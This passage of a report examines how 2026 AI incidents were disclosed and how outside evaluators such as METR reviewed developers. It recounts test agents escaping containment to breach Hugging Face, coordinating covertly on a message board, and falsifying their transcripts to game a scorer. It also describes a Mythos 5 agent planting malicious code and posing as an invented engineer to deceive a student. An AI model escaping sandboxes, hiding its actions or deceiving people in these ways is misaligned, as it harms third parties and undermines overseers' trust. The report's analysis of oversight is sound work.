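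The list also doesn't require Anthropic to warn testers. In July, Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on a Thursday, confirmed the three incidents on Friday, and told Irregular on Monday. That was quick by the standards of this case, but Irregular may have kept running other developers' models in the same environment over the weekend. Requiring developers to call the tester as soon as they suspect a fault would add very little work.

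OpenAI's August post addressed notification more directly. The company promised to review its approach to outside tests within weeks, covering isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. It also promised to set up "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". It did not say how quickly testers would have to report an incident, or whether OpenAI would tell other developers about it.

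SC Media's commentary on testing contracts suggests that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", like the records software teams keep of each change to a live system. The receipt would show which version ran, with what settings, and who approved them. If Irregular kept one for every run, it could identify the affected clients within minutes of discovering a bad setting, instead of having to search the transcripts, as Anthropic did.

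In May, before anyone had discovered the break-ins, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced models. The agencies ask companies to share incidents and near misses with government and, where appropriate, to tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

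The practices cover significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that breach its operator's limits. They explicitly include cases where the agent exploits a weakness that a person introduced by mistake, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Google's May incidents would therefore probably qualify. But Google could argue that publication was not "appropriate", and the guidance is voluntary. According to the TechRadar column, the guidance is written for the companies that run the tests and offers little to the businesses that their models attack. Later in the autumn, after Anthropic's further disclosures, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by their models, The Insider reports. The legal force of that instruction is unclear.

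Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to a source who spoke to Semafor. It has also promised clearer records of each test's setup, more manual review, and repeated checks that fictional company names have not become real ones. It wants clients and testers to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. Irregular said it would set out best practices in a white paper, and OpenAI planned to contribute, but Irregular gave no publication date. It is unclear whether the paper has appeared.

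Anthropic had transcripts of the first break-in from January, and Irregular had its own logs, but neither noticed it until Anthropic found it in August. The public heard about it on 9 September. Anthropic acted faster on the three incidents it found in July, telling Irregular and the affected organisations within three days and the public within six. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI published six days later. Google waited about seven weeks. Irregular's contracts may have required it to inform its clients, but no public commitment by the four developers clearly required them to publish. This leaves open whether the law required them to report the break-ins to a regulator.

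## Incidents that outsiders noticed first: Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, but OpenAI had linked its own agents to the attack only after Hugging Face announced it in July 2026. Later that month, a student in Texas caught an AI agent planting malicious code, without knowing that the UK AI Security Institute was running the agent. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government about files that one of its agents had opened in June.

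### What Hugging Face and OpenAI could each see

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their closed environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials and attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system.

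Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it or why. It also had trouble analysing the attack, because the leading commercial models it tried first had safeguards that block work on malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It switched to GLM, an open-weight model. OpenAI had turned off safeguards of this kind for the agents in the test, so the attackers had fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders wider use of its models.

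OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and its staff had already seen several warning signs, which its technical report of 26 August describes. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a program that supplies them with software packages. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

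On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, the next day. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were using it to work together. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had built another message board.

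Nobody at Irregular had read the evidence. OpenAI's staff had read some of it, and JFrog heard about the flaw in its product, Artifactory, within a day. But they seem to have treated the episode mainly as a software flaw. That was a reasonable way to protect Artifactory, but it didn't explain why agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had attacked it together. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

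### How they joined their evidence

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI, this time about agents interfering with the company's own research systems. At that point nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been keeping in an account on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI told the public the next day.

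Hugging Face therefore had a clue pointing to OpenAI, though it is unclear whether anyone there had recognised the server's name before 20 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked only whether it was a victim. If it had also asked for the attacker's addresses and account names and compared them with its own logs, it might have found the link three days earlier. ExploitGym kept running in the meantime, and on 19 July agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

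Hugging Face deserves credit for publishing before it knew who had attacked it. But its post may not have been essential to the discovery, because OpenAI would probably have called about the stolen credentials anyway. The private exchange of details mattered more. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists attribution and evidence among the legal questions such incidents raise. Hugging Face had a security team that could reconstruct the attack, and OpenAI called it. A small business without such a team or a call from the developer might never find out whose agent had been in its systems.

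OpenAI's first public account made its detection sound better than it was. In its July post, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, but added that OpenAI's security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, the alert that prompted OpenAI's response was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

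The agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of the services but did not mention the account holders. The August report still identifies the storage service only as "Organization 1".

OpenAI's directors heard about the incident during the response. The company said in July that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls and would give it the completed review. The directors are very unlikely to have known about the message board before the attack, since the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about it.

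### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may act against their developers, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

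The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had first planned only two of the six days. It invited the investigators back in early August, after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again in mid-August, after they pointed out gaps. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened its report. An evaluator that had to accept the first batch would have known less and might not have realised that it did.

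METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score them, correcting OpenAI's July explanation that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and worked out how to disguise what they were doing. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the cases they saw were small, but developers and evaluators can no longer assume that their old logs are accurate, and should compare them with network records that the model cannot alter.

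The investigators had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say their data did not capture a small part of the agents' activity.

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training. The three investigators could explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the 27 June alert.

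That is a serious gap, because OpenAI had most to lose from an outside judgement of the missed warnings. OpenAI did publish the warnings itself, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made them its headline. But readers have only the company's word for what its staff knew and when. METR has since said that a full investigation would need to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, as The Decoder reports, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take months.

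OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public report, and they paraphrased some others. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

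METR depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for the restrictions and asks for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. If developers won't offer this, the commenter wants the law to require it after serious incidents. METR's concerns give some support to a legal requirement, since an investigator with legal powers would not need developers to invite it back.

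### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

In late July UK AISI found that one of its tests had put outsiders at risk. It was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to reach a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. Unlike Irregular, UK AISI had left internet access open on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

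UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in 10 of the 122 runs, that went beyond the test and into the real world. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These counts may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and one agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

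That agent tried to add malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source program for scanning networks. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then posted again as "Lena Brandt", an invented German engineer, to support its own claim. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him doubt his judgement. He checked the code again with Anthropic's Claude and stood by his warning, and the program's maintainer rejected the code. Demir thought he had stopped a human hacker until UK AISI contacted him.

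UK AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and it ended all the runs within about an hour. By then the agent had argued with Demir and altered its code, so he probably spotted the attack before the institute did. His warning may have helped set off the alert, since agents used Tor when creating fake accounts, and one of these accounts answered him.

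Demir warned the maintainer, who could reject the code. He could not have warned UK AISI or Anthropic, because he did not know either was involved. An agent that acts in public could carry a label with its operator's name and a contact address, but an agent inventing false identities would presumably leave the label off. Operators therefore have to monitor their own agents, but UK AISI had no monitoring designed to follow this test while it ran.

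### What the institute owed to whom

The people the agent targeted had the most urgent need to be told. The agent had emailed myNetwork's maintainer and another developer, and some of the messages contained malicious downloads, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Anyone who had opened one would have needed to know that day. UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had dealt with. The institute says it also contacted the other affected parties, but its summary gives no dates.

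OpenAI heard on 3 August, six days after the discovery. It is unclear exactly when Anthropic heard, but it knew by 4 August, when the institute published. The evidence is the company's statement that it was investigating, which appeared in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The date matters because Anthropic's post of 30 July treated the Irregular breaches as mainly an operational failure. By then, UK AISI had spent two days examining a case in which one of the same models had deceived a real person. If Anthropic did not know about this case, the institute could have helped it avoid a claim it later withdrew. Anthropic may instead have known but kept quiet because the institute had not finished its review.

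UK AISI had some reason to take its time. It wanted to check all 122 runs and work out which model had done what. It had also suspended its own use of the most capable models, so its tests could do no further harm. But other testers may have been running the same models with the same filters off. A short call to both developers on 28 July would have let them warn those testers, and UK AISI could have sent the details later.

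A warning from Anthropic to UK AISI could also have been useful. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test at Irregular. The next day, UK AISI began its own test of Mythos 5 with open internet access. It is unclear whether Anthropic had told the institute anything, but the institute already had other reasons for caution. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and UK AISI had reported in a post that models cheated in all of its cyber tests. The institute admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

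A government institute that tests several companies' models can also see things that none of the companies can. OpenAI reported on 4 August that GPT-5.6 Sol had used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. UK AISI could trace the token because it held both companies' records, whereas OpenAI's transcripts alone would not have shown where it came from. An institute with this kind of access has a stronger duty to pass information on than a tester with a single client, although confidentiality limits what it can share about one developer with a rival.

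The public heard within a week. UK AISI left out the names of Demir and the project, which protected people who had done nothing wrong, but it published the counts, the settings and its own mistakes, such as giving some agents the instructions for the wrong range, which made their task seem impossible. The institute disclosed more than Irregular did about its tests, even though it had a reason to be vague, since it has to persuade developers to trust it with unreleased models.

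It also said that it would check its past tests for similar behaviour and intended to have METR review the incident independently. It is unclear whether that review has taken place. UK AISI's list of publications includes a follow-up post on its security changes and another, dated 23 October, on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. The institute can now look for this behaviour in simulations, without exposing a real project to it. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

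### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The case drew criticism at a parliamentary hearing in October.

Between 10 and 40 days therefore passed after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August it did. A developer may need some of that time to confirm what an agent opened, but OpenAI could have given Australia a provisional warning, as it had done with Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face of its suspicions on the day it found the matching credentials, before doing most of its investigation. The Australian government needed to check whether anyone else had got in the same way, and that check could not wait for OpenAI to finish.

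The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly not have found this incident, because METR and Redwood were looking at agents that used one message board, and almost all their transcripts dated from July. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' wider activity, and said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Even if that was true, it could have falsely reassured the owners of systems that the review had not yet reached.

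| Incident | Who could explain it | Whom they told | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, from 20 July | Hugging Face, the same day | 16 July about the attack, 21 July about OpenAI's part |
| UK AISI's test | UK AISI, from 28 July | OpenAI after six days; GitHub and Anthropic within about a week | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, from August | The Australian government, on 10 September | By October |

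As far as is known, neither OpenAI nor UK AISI had publicly promised to warn the targets of its agents within a fixed time. UK AISI's agreements with the two developers may have required it to notify them. Data breach laws may also have applied, depending on what the agents took and where. But how quickly each warning came seems to have depended mostly on the judgement of whoever held the transcripts.

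## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the right to publish

When METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its agreement with OpenAI let the company cut any non-public information from the report. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since 2025. The terms changed from one review to the next, and so did how much METR could tell the public.

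In its earliest work with developers, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. For this reason, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks people not to say that METR "audited" those models. METR did publish an account of the work in March 2023, which its *Featured Research* lists.

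| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed | What METR could say about the removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot sabotage report | The full report, internal documents, interviews | Could redact its own report | Some technical details | Whether they were justified and which ones mattered |
| March 2026, sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact its own report | Five passages | Whether they were justified and which ones mattered |
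| 20 October 2026, misalignment section of the August risk report | At least the section under review | Apparently a veto | Apparently nothing | Not applicable |
| 5 November 2026, speed of AI research | Eleven weeks of internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | That they existed and that its findings depended on them |

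### Checking the developer's own argument

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*. Sabotage here means a model, acting on its own, contributing significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a weakness in code that future models could exploit. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. It wanted practice producing such reports in case its safety policy later required them.

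METR examined Anthropic's case about the models rather than building its own, and it had better access than a reader would have. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached an autonomy threshold. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. This was a good question because a reviewer who sees only what the company offers may never learn that someone inside disagrees.

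METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its judgement to depend on. METR could publish the questions but not Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic showed METR the planned redactions and asked it to comment on them publicly. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It approved of the redactions and told readers which ones mattered to its assessment. These concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between successive models. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a note that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power, but it did not publish the figure.

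METR and Anthropic revised their documents as they talked. An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version contained 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR pointed out. The revisions improved the report but also hid some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's original argument.

METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and the revised version of 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

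METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redactions in the March version. Anthropic justified four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four passages contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic removed the fifth passage for public safety, though METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been a more accurate label. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

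METR's access to Anthropic's staff probably mattered more than the five passages. Anthropic told METR privately that a scan of training tasks, meant to find any that might reward power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also admitted to problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR reported both disclosures. The second made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

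In another case, METR dropped an objection after Anthropic explained privately why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. METR told readers that it had dropped the objection, but not what the explanation was. It also did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it shared privately. METR's approval of the five redactions is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was justified in leaving out other information.

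METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but criticised the evidence. The main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do much on its own was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR also worried that the model could tell when it was being tested. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

In May METR was harsher about a different document, the February risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size, questions and framing. METR also wrote that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. Anthropic had given METR a private supplement with some results of its internal monitoring for such an acceleration,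 according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so METR could use confidential evidence and still publish an unfavourable verdict.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic appears to have held a veto over this review and to have removed nothing from it, but there is less evidence for this than for the terms of the other reviews.

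If Anthropic held a veto, the absence of redactions is only partly reassuring. Readers can see a redaction if the evaluator is allowed to mark it, but they may never learn of a review that the developer blocked. An evaluator who knows the developer can block publication also has a reason to soften the draft, and the softened text would look complete. A heavily redacted report can be more informative than an unredacted one that the developer could have blocked, provided the evaluator can say what is missing.

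### What METR learned about the speed of research

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A large speedup could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post, quotes METR's description of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training, figures for computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. The two sides had agreed on the topics beforehand and left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide data. But it gave METR a lot of time with two researchers whom METR considered the best informed on how to measure the acceleration.

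METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate draws partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speedup.

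It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, this means that without AI Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain.

Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from public information. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

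METR had several doubts about its own result. AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in less tidy work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration if AI is taking over more of the research. It found no obstacle likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

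### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe its access in general terms. It could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

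On most subjects, readers received a conclusion without the data behind it.

| Subject | What METR saw | What readers got |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | Scores for unreleased models, sample tasks and answers | A rate 1.9 times the old one, with its interval |
| Computing power for training | Figures for many areas of training | A statement that its growth did not explain the acceleration |
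| Obstacles to further progress | Data on training methods, efficiency and computing power | A statement that METR saw no significant obstacle within 12 months |
| Effect on staff | Interviews and internal surveys | Reports of large gains, including a poll average of about 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence |
| Research by AI without human help | Internal documents | A statement that its role may soon grow |

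METR's report also has a table listing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A German translation of the report's opening, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's assurance that this table or other explanations in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge how much the missing evidence supports the estimate.

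METR complained that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. The complaint is especially strong here because much of the evidence allowed several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another expert might well have reached a different figure.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as Responsible Scaling Officer, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that describing what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for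 going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

The roadmap argument is fairly strong. If a few ways of using AI account for most of the acceleration, naming them would help every competitor, including less careful ones. METR had accepted similar reasons for some of the redactions in 2025 and March 2026.

But the argument supports keeping the evidence from competitors, and Anthropic could do that while showing the full report to a government institute or a second evaluator. Either could read it under a confidentiality agreement and say publicly whether METR's estimate was reasonable. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would also give the evidence to people who could act on it. Sharing the report more widely would increase the risk of a leak. McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off and said Anthropic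 was still weighing them, but he did not discuss sharing the full report confidentially.

The commercial reason is harder to assess. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what might be the largest offering ever. It had an obvious interest in protecting its methods, which would lead to many of the same redactions as a concern for safety. In March METR had been able to say which label fitted each redaction, but the rights it described in November were narrower. Readers could have judged McCandlish's defence better if METR had been able to say how many redactions protected the public and how many protected only Anthropic's business.

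Anthropic did let METR publish some unwelcome conclusions. In a separate review, also published on 5 November, METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The headline finding also came out while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower progress. But investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast, so we can't tell from this case how Anthropic would treat a finding that alarmed investors as well as safety researchers.

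### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its August risk report, the company still rated the danger from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report, notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because models had become too capable for its best tests.

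Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' assessment with the policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". This was her own view; METR's stated conclusion was that further progress carried a significant risk of even faster acceleration. McCandlish took no position on the threshold in his reply. He wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and promised that the company would report within weeks on where it stood under the policy.

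Anthropic and Cotra could both accept the figure of 1.9 and still disagree. A doubling on benchmark tasks may not mean a doubling in overall progress, and some of the acceleration had other causes, particularly in late 2025. The answer also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline.

Anthropic set the threshold, decides whether it has crossed that threshold, and controlled what METR could publish about the evidence. If the company concludes that it is still below the threshold, an outsider who disagrees will have to argue without most of the best evidence, which METR has but can't publish.

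### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei promised evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The work on the speed of research began earlier, under a separate arrangement.

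The embedded evaluators have a much stronger right to publish. They can report on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval, though Anthropic can still redact some kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Other evaluators may have weaker publishing rights. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic has approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face, and will sort evaluators into three tiers by their access and whether they need permission to publish.

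These terms would probably have prevented many of the November redactions. For example, staff surveys and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents do not obviously fall into any of the reported categories. But CNA gives the categories as examples, so the full list may be longer, and a company could stretch "architecture" to cover much of its research. Much will depend on who settles disputes over whether a passage falls into a permitted category.

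OpenAI has made less progress. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. Both researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

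For readers, that restriction is worse than the terms of the November assessment, under which METR could warn them that important evidence was missing from its report on Anthropic. Under the OpenAI pilot's terms, readers might not be able to tell from the summary whether the company had removed nothing or the most worrying paragraph. An evaluator should therefore insist on the right to disclose redactions, even if it has to accept limits on everything else.

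In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom attribute their dismissal to the way they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them which documents exist and what to ask about, so a generous right to publish does little if employees are afraid to speak to them.

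### Whom the evaluators may alert

At Anthropic, METR's embedded evaluators can warn the public by publishing a report. It is less clear whether they may go directly to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or a government, because the reported terms don't mention such a right and CNBC lists the reporting structure among the questions the companies have left open.

Suppose METR's staff discover that a model in use inside Anthropic is disguising what it does, and the managers responsible decide to keep using it. METR could write a public report, but that would take time, and the proof might depend on details of the model's architecture, which Anthropic could redact. A confidential call to the Trust would give all the evidence, on the same day, to people with some power over the company. UK AISI could do something similar for governments, since it already handles confidential information about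 several developers' models.

McCandlish's objection to publishing the evidence for the November findings would not apply to such a private warning, because competitors would not see it. Developers may fear that evaluators would go to a government over every minor disagreement, but the contract could limit direct warnings to serious and urgent dangers and require the evaluator to tell management at the same time. A right to go to the board is even easier to defend, because no information would leave the company.

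Even a broad right to speak would not require METR to disclose anything. The law can give a statutory auditor duties that the company cannot negotiate away, but an embedded evaluator's known rights come from its agreement with the developer. Anthropic's promise not to block publication is valuable, but the public has no obvious way to enforce it.

### Who pays METR

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. AI companies do give it access to their models and free *tokens*, the units they use to measure and charge for a model's use. METR discloses that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

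According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they can't, for instance, own its shares or receive funding from it. METR appears to meet this standard if free use of models does not count as funding. But free use can be worth a lot of money, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation, and a company that withdrew it would disrupt the research of an evaluator that relied on it.

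METR probably depends more on access than on tokens. It could replace a lost donor, but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's unreleased models. Amodei also named METR in his essay as a suitable evaluator, so the company under review helped choose its reviewer. Still, METR kept its access after its criticism in May, and Anthropic let it see far more in the autumn. This is some evidence that an evaluator can be critical and still be invited back, at least by a developer that advertises its openness.

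Donations may not support a whole industry of evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "is money" and asked who would pay for this work. A firm that depends on developers' fees would have more reason than METR to please them, and would need stronger rights to publish for the public to trust its results.

In the November case, Anthropic held the evidence from the start, and METR collected it over 11 weeks. The public learned METR's conclusions a week after the assessment ended, but most of the evidence METR found most informative remains secret. METR's agreement allowed it to publish those conclusions and to disclose the redactions. No known law required Anthropic to invite METR to do the assessment, or METR to tell anyone what it found.

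## What product, drug and audit law require a firm to find out

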